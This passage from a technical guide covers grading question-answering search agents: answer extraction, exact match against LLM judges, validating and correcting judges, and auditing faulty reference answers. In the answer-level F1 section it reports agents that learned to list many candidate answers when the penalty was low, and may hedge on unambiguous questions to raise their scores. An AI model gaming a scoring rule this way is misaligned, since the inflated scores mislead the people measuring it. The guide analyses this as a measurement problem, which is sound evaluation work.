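extract("There is no doubt that both are American")   -> none

# Normalisation
N("A.C. Milan")                                       -> "ac milan"
N("A-ha")                                             -> "aha"
N("  The   Beatles. ")                                -> "beatles"
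N("The The")                                          -> ""

# Scores
EM("NYC", ["New York City", "NYC"])                   -> 1
EM("12 March 1985", ["12 March 1958"])                -> 0
F1("12 March 1985", ["12 March 1958"])                -> 0.67
F1("New York, New York", ["New York"])                -> 0.67
F1("Yes, both are", ["yes"])                          -> 0
EM(none, ["The The"])                                 -> 0
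```

The idea for the fifth extraction test comes from *SEPAL*, whose tests check that an ordinary "yes" or "no" in the reasoning doesn't count as a final answer.

A few checks on the whole dataset can find problems that individual tests miss:

- **Grade the reference answers as if an agent had submitted them.** Put each one in the required format and run the full grader. Exact match should be 100%, and any failure points to a bug in extraction or in the handling of special characters.
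- **Grade each question with another question's answer.** Exact match should be close to zero on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it should be around 5%, because so many of its answers are "yes" or "no" that some will agree by chance. A high substring score here probably means that some reference answers are very short.
- **List the reference answers that normalisation damages.** These include any that become empty, lose a decimal point or contain a separate "a" that isn't an article.
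- **Compare the scores for each answer.** An exact match should always have an F1 and a substring score of 1, except when normalisation leaves nothing.
- **Run the dataset's official script on the same answers.** The totals should agree, apart from deliberate changes such as added aliases.

The builder should also read some of the answers that failed exact match, starting with those with a high F1, and can send them to a judge model. But checking only high-F1 answers will miss pairs like "five" and "5", which share no words.

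Bugs in the extractor will still turn up later. During development, *SEPAL* found that its extractor rejected valid answers such as "A: Yes" on a yes/no dataset. It corrected the shared extractor and regraded every affected response from the saved text, without running the models again. It also stores the extractor's version with each set of scores, so readers can tell which results came before the fix.

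## Grading with a language model when strings do not match

String matching rejects some right answers, such as "five" when the reference answer is "5". A judge model can accept them because it compares meanings. But judge models also make mistakes, and a builder has to measure how often this happens before relying on the scores.

### Why string matching broke down

Exact match worked tolerably well when systems copied their answers from a passage. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) measured how it performed once models wrote answers in their own words. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a popular set of factual questions. Two people graded every answer without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled the 13.6% of cases where they disagreed. The last column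 shows the scores when InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, graded the answers.

| System (% right) | Exact match | People | InstructGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (copies answers from passages) | 45.9 | 58.8 | 55.1 |
| EMDR² (best under exact match) | 53.2 | 73.1 | 68.4 |
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9 | 75.8 | 67.8 |

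Both versions of InstructGPT ranked at the bottom of the 12 systems by exact match, but the version with examples ranked first when people graded the answers. Adding the examples raised exact match by 21 points but human-graded accuracy by only 4, so most of the apparent gain came from the form of the answers. More than half of the correct answers that failed to match had the same meaning as the reference answer but different wording, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar".

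### What the judge sees and returns

A judge needs the question, all the reference answers and the agent's extracted answer. The question matters because "McComb" is a complete answer to "in which city?" but not to "in which city and state?" Judges without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes.

The judge usually doesn't need the passages. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested judges on four datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and often got the best results without giving the judge passages or worked examples. Their best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a correlation of 0.85 with human verdicts, compared with 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. It graded numerical answers well and job titles less well.

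In those tests, the wording of the prompt had little effect on the scores, but the choice of judge changed them a lot. Three judges graded the same 2WikiMultiHopQA answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and put its accuracy at 46.7%, 56.7% and 65.7%. A score from an LLM judge is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the judge.

A paper that uses a language model as a judge should also print the judge's prompt, because grading rules differ. In the ReSearch experiments, Chen and colleagues gave the judge a list of reference answers and asked whether the agent's answer meant the same as at least one of them. The judge wrote a short rationale, then "correct" or "incorrect". The R1-Searcher prompt from Song and colleagues is shorter, allows only True or False, and requires the answer to fully match the reference's meaning and key information. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*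 (2026) is stricter and lets its judges overlook only differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing, so a synonym counts as wrong.

*Diagram-MMU* (2026), a test on scientific diagrams, adds a third verdict, Unattempted, which keeps missing answers separate from wrong ones.

The rationale is also worth saving. During development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the reference list. A rejected answer that recurs is a good candidate for a new alias.

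### Long, hedged and multiple answers

Judges need explicit rules for answers that contain more than the reference. These are sensible defaults for questions with one short answer:

- **Long answers:** accept accurate extra detail if the answer itself is clear.
- **Hedged answers:** accept "probably McComb, Mississippi", because the agent still chose one place. Reject "Houston, Texas or McComb, Mississippi".
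- **Several answers:** accept them only if every one is right. If the question asks for a list, require all the items and ignore their order.
- **Counts:** if the question asks "how many", require the number.

Worked examples can make such rules clearer. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) grades HotpotQA answers with a prompt that includes a question with two accepted authors, William Shakespeare and Roma Gill. The prompt marks "Roma Gill and W Shakespeare" as correct and the blend "Roma Shakespeare" as incorrect. An example that pairs a right name with a wrong one would also help, since an agent that is guessing would answer this way.

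Answers with extra detail are the hardest to grade, because some of the detail may be invented. In the experiment by Kamalloo and colleagues, people rejected 86 of the answers InstructGPT gave when prompted without examples, and 47 of those contained claims that the annotators could not trace to a source. As a judge, GPT-4 accepted only 9 of the 47, but InstructGPT accepted 30, which helps explain why it ranked the two versions in the wrong order.

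Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, address this with eight classes of answer. Here they are in order from best to worst, applied mostly to the question about where the singer behind Curious was born:

| Class | Example | Suggested grade |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | McComb, Mississippi | Right |
| Equivalent | The city of McComb in Mississippi | Right |
| Alternative-correct | A different valid set, for "Name three cities in Europe" | Right |
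| Overinclusive-valid | McComb, Mississippi, which is in Pike County | Right |
| Partial | McComb | Wrong |
| Overinclusive-invalid | McComb, Mississippi, the state capital | Wrong, but count separately |
| Invalid | Elizabeth Arden | Wrong |
| Contradictory | Houston, Texas | Wrong |

The first three classes rank about equally, and Yotkova and colleagues let users change the order of neighbouring classes. The grades in the last column are one way to turn the scheme into a single score. A builder who cares only about the birthplace could accept the sixth answer, as long as they state this in the paper.

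Separating valid from invented detail automatically is still difficult. Yotkova and colleagues also built a metric that turns each answer into a statement and checks whether it follows from the reference statement, and vice versa. The metric ranks an answer with valid detail above one with invented detail 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tested it on school and university questions, not multi-hop ones. A language model judge has a similar problem, because it can't check a claim about the state capital against the reference "McComb, Mississippi". The simplest remedy is to require short answers, which leave less room for invented detail.

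### Calling the judge only after a failed exact match

Many environments grade answers in two steps, first by exact match and then with a judge. For the search questions in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), an exact match gets the point immediately. If the match fails but the episode contains an extracted answer, a judge grades that answer. Ho, Huang and colleagues also recommend using the judge only when exact match fails.

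Calling the judge only when the strings do not match saves money, since an agent with 44% exact match would need about 4,150 judge calls for HotpotQA's 7,405 validation questions. It also prevents the judge from rejecting an answer that is identical to the reference.

The judge grades only answers that fail string matching, so it can only add points. It can recover correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, but it does not check wrong answers that already match, such as "15 million" for "1.5 million". It also cannot detect a lucky "yes" or a wrong reference answer. Each wrong answer it accepts raises the score, and no mistaken rejections of exact matches offset the increase.

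### How far the two scores differ

The table shows two systems with both scores reported. The ReSearch agent is the version trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the other system, from *MemRetriever* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model is trained to search, and GPT-4o-mini writes the answers from what it finds. The last column is the share of answers failing exact match that the judge accepted, assuming it also accepted every exact match.

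| System and dataset (%) | Exact match | Judge | Gap (points) | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSearch, HotpotQA | 43.5 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 36 |
| ReSearch, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.6 | 54.2 | 6.6 | 13 |
| ReSearch, MuSiQue | 22.3 | 33.4 | 11.1 | 14 |
| ReSearch, Bamboogle | 42.4 | 54.4 | 12.0 | 21 |
| MemRetriever, HotpotQA | 54.0 | 85.0 | 31.0 | 67 |
| MemRetriever, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 55.0 | 67.0 | 12.0 | 27 |
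| MemRetriever, MuSiQue | 37.0 | 50.5 | 13.5 | 21 |

The 36% for ReSearch on HotpotQA is plausible, since Yao and colleagues checked failed ReAct episodes by hand and found that 29% had a right answer in the wrong form. MemRetriever's 67% is surprisingly high. Its answers came from a general model that was not trained in HotpotQA's short style, which would produce more mismatches, but a lenient judge could also explain the high figure. Only human labels could distinguish the two explanations. Jiang and colleagues used 200 questions per dataset, so each score could be off by several points, but not by the 31 points that separate the two systems.

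The gap is smallest for ReSearch on 2WikiMultiHopQA, probably because many of the dataset's answers are "yes" or "no", which are hard to reword.

No fixed correction can convert exact-match scores into judge scores, or the reverse, because the gap between them also depends on the method. With Chen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, IRCoT scored 8 points below a single search under exact match but almost the same under the judge. With their smaller model, IRCoT also compared better with a single search under the judge than under exact match.

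Song and colleagues compared a judge with substring match, which already accepts many longer answers. Their Qwen agent's scores were closer, at 65.4% by substring and 75.0% by the judge on HotpotQA, and 63.6% and 65.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of their baselines scored much lower under the judge. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, IRCoT with GPT-4o-mini fell from 49.2% by substring to 11.4% under the judge, while Self-Ask rose from 33.6% to 47.8%. IRCoT writes out its reasoning, so its text may have mentioned the reference answer without settling on it, or contained the answer "no" inside a longer word. One would need to read the transcripts before concluding from the 38-point drop that IRCoT is worse.

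*DLLM-Searcher* (2026) calls exact match unsuitable for its search agent and reports only a substring score and a judge score. Including exact match would have taken little extra work and made comparison with older results easier.

### Mistakes that judges make

A language model judge and a string matcher can produce similar total scores while disagreeing on individual answers. In *ReCoQA* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested agents on questions about Chinese real estate, using a database and map services. Judge scores differed from exact match by at most 0.31 percentage points for all four models. But the judge rejected correct lists whose items were in a different order from the reference answer, and accepted lists of items when the question asked for a number. These errors push the score in opposite directions and can cancel out.

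Zhang and colleagues conclude that exact match is the more reliable metric for their dataset. That is reasonable because the answers are precise values and names from a database, so exact match rejects few correct ones. The argument is weaker for HotpotQA, where people wrote the questions and each answer has only one accepted wording.

A judge may also ignore a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones and asking judges to grade strictly against the reference supplied. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. The worst failures were cases where the judge rejected an agent's answer that matched the new reference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding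 examples and giving more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer judges may be much less prone to this problem. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models could make it worse, because GPT-5.2 declined most steeply in its tests of conflicting knowledge. But that is inferred from a different task, while the GPT-5 result measures grading directly. The problem matters most when reference answers are outdated, because a judge's verdict may then depend on whether it follows the dataset or its own knowledge.

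Using several judges helps with errors that only one of them makes. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of three judges from different companies. A majority vote can't fix errors that the judges share, such as rejecting a valid answer that is missing from the references.

### Why raw agreement is not enough

Papers often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. If 90% of an agent's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

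```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is what two graders would reach if each kept its overall share of "right" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the judge that accepts everything gets, means agreement no better than chance.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, about 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.48. Chance agreement alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because 85% agreement on three equally common labels (A, B and tie) would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa probably includes them. On RewardBench, which has only two options, GPT-4o's 88.3%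 agreement gave a kappa of 0.745, close to the value expected if both options were equally common.

These values do not apply directly to HotpotQA, because choosing between two replies is a different task from checking a short answer. Even so, getting the same verdicts from a judge twice does not show that they are right. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when Norman and colleagues repeated its MT-Bench judgements, but its kappa on a harder test was 0.289.

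Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all answers belong to one class. In *Diagram-MMU*, string rules agreed with people on 99.2% of 130 answers but had a kappa of 0, because almost every answer was correct. It is therefore better to also report sensitivity, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, publishes the counts needed to calculate agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity. The judge and the human raters both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge alone accepted 0.9%, and the raters alone accepted 10.8%. Agreement was a respectable 88.3%, as was kappa, which works out at 0.74, but the judge's sensitivity was only 0.85, compared with a specificity of 0.97. As a result, the judge put accuracy at 62.1%, while the raters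 put it at 72.0%.

### How to validate a judge

A builder can validate a judge in a few days with saved episodes:

1. Grade one full run with exact match and with the judge, and sort the answers into four groups by the two verdicts.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, with extra answers from the groups where the verdicts differ or the judge could easily be wrong.
3. Have two people label each answer as right or wrong, using the same written rules as the judge but without seeing either verdict. A third person settles disagreements. Set aside questions whose reference answer looks wrong.
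4. Report kappa between the two people. It was 0.88 in *Beyond Case Law*, and a similar measure was 0.73 for Kamalloo and colleagues. If people can't agree, the rules need work before the judge does.
5. Weight each group by its share of the full run, then calculate the judge's sensitivity, specificity and kappa.
6. Repeat this after changing the judge, its prompt or the style of the agent's answers.

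The weighting in step 5 is easy to forget. Here is an invented example with 550 labelled answers:

| Group | Share of the run | Labelled | Truly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 43% | 100 | 100 |
| Only the judge accepts | 19% | 200 | 166 |
| Only exact match accepts | 1% | 50 | 50 |
| Both reject | 37% | 200 | 4 |

With the correct weights, sensitivity is 0.97, specificity is 0.92 and kappa is 0.90. Without them, sensitivity appears to be 0.83 and specificity 0.85, because difficult cases make up a much larger share of the sample than of the run.

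### Correcting the judged score

The judge in this example accepted 62% of the answers. Some of those were wrong, and it also rejected some right ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old formula from medical testing that accounts for both errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two lines:

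```
judged = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

true   = (judged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
       = (0.62 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.92 − 1)
       = 0.54 / 0.89
       = 0.61
```

About 61% of the answers were actually correct. The judge lowered the score by 1.8 points by rejecting correct answers and raised it by 3.1 points by accepting wrong ones, so the errors mostly cancelled and the correction is small. With the error rates from *Beyond Case Law*, almost the same judged score would be corrected to 72%.

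For the run in the table, the weighted labels already give 61%. The formula is more useful for later runs, when the builder has judge verdicts but no new labels. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true accuracy below 73% and understates any above it. It also shrinks differences between agents, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 8.9.

The corrected score has its own uncertainty, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate from the test set and the labelled sample together. For large samples, the variance is:

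```
[ judged × (1 − judged) / n
  + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m0
  + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m1 ]
/ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²
```

Here n is the number of judged answers, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of labelled answers that were truly wrong and truly right. Suppose the builder judges 7,405 answers and has a simple random sample of 500 labelled answers, 200 wrong and 300 right. The 95% interval is then 61% plus or minus about 2.5 points, which includes the uncorrected 62%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the labels, so judging more answers would barely narrow the interval. A sample drawn by group, as in the table, needs a different calculation, such as repeatedly resampling within each group.

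With two-step grading, the builder should measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity only on answers that fail exact match, and correct only the judge's part of the score. Suppose exact match accepts 44% of answers and the judge accepts 32% of the rest, for a total of 62%. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.97 and its specificity is 0.92 on those remaining answers, correction lowers its acceptance rate from 32% to 27% and the total to 59%. The same error rates distort the score more here because most answers that reach the judge are wrong.

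The correction works poorly with a weak judge, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is then close to zero. It can also distort comparisons, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one set of error rates to two models when the judge grades them differently. Suppose two agents are both truly right 61% of the time, but the second writes longer answers and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.85. Correcting both agents' scores with a specificity of 0.92 would put the second at 64%, a false lead of three points. Estimating the judge's error rates separately, from a labelled sample of each agent's answers, avoids this.

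## Wrong, ambiguous and outdated reference answers

A judge model still grades against the answer stored in the dataset. If that answer is wrong, incomplete or out of date, even a perfect judge will reject correct answers.

### One example of each fault

One HotpotQA question has a wrong reference answer. It asks which river a large African bovine can be seen bathing in at the Mwabvi Wildlife Reserve. According to the supporting passage, the buffalo bathes in the Mwabvi river, but the reference answer is "Buffalo". An agent therefore scores 0 for naming the river and 1 for naming the animal. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) lists this as a label error.

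**Several valid answers.** One question in MuSiQue is who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, has released records on both Warner Bros. Records and Columbia. The reference answer is Warner Music Group, which owns Warner Bros. Records. In *A²SEARCH*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) found equally good evidence for Sony Music Entertainment, which owns Columbia.

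In July 2025 Vietnam merged many of its provinces, and the town of Hội An, long part of Quảng Nam, became part of Da Nang. Any older question that asks for its province now has an outdated reference answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a test built from this reform. It stores the old answers and includes, as a control, places that the reform did not affect.

The same problem can affect some questions in the four datasets. One question in MuSiQue is which team the 2017 BBC African Footballer of the Year plays for. The winner was Mohamed Salah, and the reference answer is the Egypt national team. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *REALHOP* that models answer with Salah's club. The club is also a valid answer, but it changes with every transfer.

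*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines drift as a difference between the recorded answers at two dates. In a search environment, the relevant dates are those of the reference answer and the corpus. With the 2018 Wikipedia dump, both are old, so an agent that trusts its passages will usually match the reference. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) warns that outdated passages pull models towards obsolete answers, but in this case that raises the score. With live search, an agent that gives the current answer can be marked wrong because the reference is outdated.

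*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) points out that early question sets such as Natural Questions, one of MuSiQue's sources, treat answers as fixed. But outdated answers are probably the rarest of these faults in the four datasets, because most of their questions are about births, films and other settled facts.

### What people found when they checked the labels

Yao and colleagues found that the answer was right in 29% of failed ReAct episodes, an early hint of the problem. They called this category "label ambiguity", but it includes answers that differed from the reference only in wording, so the figure doesn't show how many references were faulty.

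Vendrow and colleagues checked a sample of 250 HotpotQA questions. They gave the questions and their passages to several leading models, then read every question on which at least one model disagreed with the reference answer. They removed 66 questions (26%) as badly written and corrected the reference answer for another six (2.4%). Most of the problems they found in reading-comprehension datasets were questions so open that nobody could list every acceptable answer. For the questions they kept, they added missing aliases, such as "Salma Hayek" for "Salma Hayek Pinault", but didn't count these as errors.

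This clean-up cut the average number of apparent errors per model by 91%, even though Vendrow and colleagues had already used GPT-4o to accept answers that meant the same as the original reference. Four of the 24 models made no mistakes on the remaining 184 questions.

The 26% has a margin of error of about five or six points either way. It also reflects a strict standard, because the aim was a test on which a perfect score is possible. A builder with a good judge could keep some of those 66 questions. But nobody read the questions on which every model agreed with the reference, and some of those may be faulty too.

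Tao and colleagues did a smaller check on MuSiQue. They sampled 80 questions and read those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly. Seven, or 9% of the sample, were defective or had a defective reference answer. This is a lower bound because the check skipped ambiguous questions on which most models happened to choose the reference answer.

### How A²Search looks for second answers

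Reading thousands of questions by hand is slow, so Zhang, Niu and colleagues automated the search for valid alternatives. They started with 49,938 training questions: all of MuSiQue's, 15,000 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 15,000 from Natural Questions, which is single-hop. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** Five trained search agents (two ReSearch models and three Search-R1 models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters) each attempted every question 16 times, using E5 and the 2018 dump. This produced about 3.99 million episodes.
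2. **Filtering.** A judge model removed answers that meant the same as the reference. If an agent never produced the reference in its 16 attempts, the pipeline dropped all its answers to that question, on the assumption that the question was too hard for it. After the removal of duplicates, 208,829 episodes remained.
3. **Checking the evidence.** Four verifier models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini) read each episode and labelled its answer as supported, partially supported or not supported. Only the search results counted as evidence. The pipeline kept an answer if at least three verifiers called it supported, which left 19,529 episodes.
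4. **Grouping.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet merged answers with the same meaning, such as "NDZ" and "Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma", and kept the variants as aliases.

In the end 19.0% of the questions had at least one alternative answer, and 27.6% of those from MuSiQue did.

Two of the researchers then checked samples of 100 accepted answers by hand. They agreed that 96% were valid alternatives under the three-vote rule, compared with 64% with one vote, 79% with two and 99% with all four.

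For the evaluation questions, Zhang, Niu and colleagues ran the last three steps on six attempts per agent. They found a valid alternative answer for 19.7% of the questions in MuSiQue, 11.1% in HotpotQA, 8.6% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 8.0% in Bamboogle (10 of 125 questions).

### Are these estimates too high or too low?

They could be too high because the verifiers had lenient instructions, which were not to challenge the question and to accept a short answer based on one reasonable reading. Some alternatives are only more specific versions of the reference. One 2WikiMultiHopQA question asks where Hayranidil Kadın's husband died. The reference is Constantinople, and the alternative is the Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. The researchers also did the human check themselves, and it was small and covered only answers to training questions.

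The reasons to think they are too low are stronger. The three-vote rule is strict, and the human check lets us estimate how many valid answers it discards. At least one verifier supported 56,986 answers, and if 64% of those were valid, that makes about 36,500. The rule kept 19,529 answers, of which about 18,700 were valid, so it discarded roughly half of the valid ones. It missed a smaller share of questions, since some questions that lost a valid answer kept another.

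The agents also came from only two families, both trained on single reference answers, so they have learned to give the kind of answer that annotators chose. The filtering step also hides most wrong references. If an agent never answers "Buffalo" to the question about the river, the filter drops all its answers to that question, including the right one. These percentages therefore leave out most of the errors caused by wrong references.

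Fewer attempts may also have lowered the estimates, since MuSiQue's rate was 27.6% with 16 attempts per agent and 19.7% with six. But 2WikiMultiHopQA's rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, so differences between the question sets must matter too.

### Ambiguous wording and ambiguous answers

*MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines the wording of the questions rather than the agents' answers. One example question is about the best-selling pickup from the company that makes the "Mustang". If the Mustang is a car, the company is Ford and the pickup is a truck. If it is a guitar, the company is Fender and the pickup is the part that senses the strings. An agent that settles on the car at the first hop will not notice that "pickup" was ambiguous.

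They distinguish three types of ambiguity:

- **Semantic:** one name refers to several things, as with the Mustang.
- **Syntactic:** the sentence has two structures. If a detective saw a suspect with a telescope, either of them may have had it.
- **Constraint:** a detail is more specific than the sources. A question about the highest mountain in Europe could mean Mont Blanc or Mount Elbrus, which leads to different countries.

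Four language models checked 24,834 MuSiQue questions for each type of ambiguity, and a label counted only if all four agreed. They labelled 38% as semantically ambiguous, 35% as syntactically ambiguous and 47% as having an ambiguous constraint; some questions received more than one label.

These figures are far above the A²Search estimates because they include questions that have more than one reading but only one answer. Two readings can lead to the same answer, or only one answer can be found. Park and colleagues removed such cases and many others, which left a benchmark of 2,209 questions. Five people checked 60 of these and found about 90% valid in every respect. This supports the quality of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how common ambiguity is in MuSiQue, because nobody checked the questions that the models had rejected.

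The A²Search rate is more useful for grading, but MARCH also reports that ambiguous questions have more hops, averaging 2.44 compared with 2.07 for unambiguous ones in samples of 1,000 from each group. Some of the fall in MuSiQue scores from two hops to four may therefore come from the reference answers.

### What ambiguity does to a score

Suppose an agent always finds a valid answer, and picks at random when there are several. The share of questions it loses through no fault of its own is:

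```
lost = ambiguous share × alternatives / (alternatives + 1)
     = 19.7% × 1 / 2
     = 9.85%        (MuSiQue, one alternative per ambiguous question)
```

So a flawless agent would score about 90% on MuSiQue. The same calculation gives about 94% on HotpotQA and 96% on both 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle.

Current agents score well below these ceilings. They also lose fewer points to flawed reference answers than a perfect agent would, because they can only lose points on questions they answered correctly. An agent that gives valid answers to 40% of MuSiQue questions would lose about four points if ambiguity were as common among those questions as in the whole dataset.

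Ambiguous references can distort comparisons between agents more than they distort individual scores. An agent trained on a dataset's references learns the annotators' habits, such as naming a city rather than a building. If two agents were both flawless on MuSiQue, but one gave the reference answer to 70% of the ambiguous questions and the other to 50%, their scores would differ by four points, which a paper would probably report as better search.

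### Answer-level F1

One response is to let the agent give several answers. A²Search scores the list with answer-level F1, which works like token F1 but counts whole answers instead of words:

```
precision = references matched / answers given
recall    = references matched / references
F1        = 2 × references matched / (answers given + references)
```

Here is how it would grade five responses to the question about the record label, with Warner Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment as reference answers and "Sony Music" as an alias. The last column is the reward the agent would get in training if it followed the required format.

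| Agent's answers | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner Music Group | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Warner Music Group; Sony Music Entertainment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Warner Music Group; Sony Music Entertainment; Universal | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Sony Music; Sony Music Entertainment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Universal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Two names for the same company match only one reference, so an agent can't gain by adding synonyms. If at least one answer matches, the reward is 1 − 0.4 × (1 − F1). When the weight was 0.2 instead of 0.4, the penalty for wrong extra answers was so small that the agent learned to list many candidates, and at 0.8 it went back to giving almost exactly one.

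The method works well if the references include every valid answer. But on the four multi-hop test sets, Zhang, Niu and colleagues scored their agents against the original single references. An agent that can't decide between two candidates then has an expected score of 0.50 if it picks one at random and 0.67 if it names both, whether or not the question is ambiguous.

This makes their main result harder to interpret. Their 7-billion-parameter agent scored 30.1% on MuSiQue, compared with 25.4% for an agent they trained on the same questions with single references. The higher-scoring agent gave more than one answer to 47% of questions in MuSiQue, 28% in HotpotQA and 21% in 2WikiMultiHopQA, each more than twice the estimated share of ambiguous questions. Either those estimates are much too low or the agent often hedges by giving several answers to unambiguous questions.

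But hedging can't explain all of the gain. In a single attempt, the agent's answers included the reference for 34.8% of MuSiQue questions, whereas the agent trained on single references found it for 30.9% in three attempts. Scoring both agents on a few hundred questions with complete, hand-checked references would show how much of the gain is real.

A builder who wants scores that others can compare should keep asking for one answer and accept a match with any valid reference answer. Answer-level F1 is better when the user needs to see every valid answer.

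### How to audit the references

Manual checking of MuSiQue questions takes about four minutes each, according to *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), whose annotators were labelling reasoning errors. At that rate all 2,417 validation questions would take 160 hours. Looking for a second valid answer is probably slower, because the reviewer has to search as well as read. A partial audit is more realistic, and this order makes good use of the time:

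1. **Read a random sample of about 200 questions.** Only a random sample can show how common the faults are.
2. **Find questions on which different models agree with each other but not with the reference.** These are the most likely to have a wrong or outdated reference.
3. **Find questions on which repeated attempts split between the reference and one other answer.** These are probably ambiguous.
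4. **Search for wording that dates**, such as "current", "largest" or "plays for". This matters most with live search.

The models should come from several families. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 106 of the 1,082 annotations in a long-document test after checking questions where one system's confident answer had been marked wrong. This method finds errors quickly, but the corrections mostly raise the score of the system used to find them. Zhang acknowledges that the overall error rate remains unknown.

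A disagreement is only a reason to check the question. In *AgentHop* (2026), a multi-hop test on scientific papers, the audit flagged 116 questions, and manual review removed only 35.

Two people should review each flagged question without knowing which agent gave which answer, and a third should settle disagreements. *XHotpotQA* sets out this procedure for its translated questions and sorts errors by whether they are cosmetic, affect the metric, change the reasoning, or invalidate the label. Reviewers need to read the whole question together with its passages, because a fault in the bridge entity can't be seen in any one sentence.

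Each change needs a record that lets a reader disagree with it. Zhang publishes the original annotation, the correction and the page or arithmetic behind it, along with the untouched original file. For the question about the river, a record could look like this:

```
item:         HotpotQA, question identifier, dataset version
old answer:   Buffalo
new answers:  Mwabvi river; Mwabvi
fault:        wrong reference
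consequence:  invalidates the label
evidence:     article "Mwabvi Wildlife Reserve", corpus date
found by:     models agreed with each other, not with the reference
decided by:   two reviewers, no disagreement
```

### Dropping, repairing or widening

Once reviewers confirm a fault, the builder can drop the question, repair it or widen the reference to accept more answers. Tao and colleagues dropped all seven of their faulty MuSiQue questions, which was reasonable for a small experiment. The last column here suggests what a builder could do with six of them:

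| Question asks for | Reference | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A county that borders Bancroft's county | Haliburton County | Several counties border it | Widen to all of them |
| The team of the 2017 African Footballer of the Year | Egypt national football team | Club or country | Reword to ask for the national team |
| The child of Mahmoud Mirza's father | Ahmad Shah Qajar | Mahmoud Mirza is also a child of that father | Reword to ask for the brother who became shah |
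| When the RX 350's body style changed | Sales began worldwide in April 2012 | The reference is a sentence, and models answer "March 2012" | Check the date and replace the reference |
| A mountain visible from Portland | Tualatin Mountains | Several are visible, with no clear limit | Drop |
| How a people were expelled from a border of Thailand | The dynasty regrouped and defeated the Portuguese | The four hops make no sense together | Drop |

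**Dropping** faulty questions is quick and can't introduce a new error, but it changes the mix of questions. Ambiguous questions have more hops, so removing them makes the test easier. When *ConRAG*, the method with the larger passage pools, excluded questions with a link that no document supported, its samples of 1,000 MuSiQue questions shrank to about 840 and its scores rose by 3 to 5 points. Its scores barely changed on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where few questions had this fault.

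**Repairing** keeps the question but changes its reference answer or wording. If only the reference changes, the builder can regrade saved episodes, but a reworded question needs new episodes. Rewording can also create new ambiguity. Zhang tried to clarify a question about a company's total debt by specifying "all debt plus all lease liabilities", then found short-term borrowings in a footnote that also counted as "all debt". Naming the exact balance sheet lines resolved the ambiguity.

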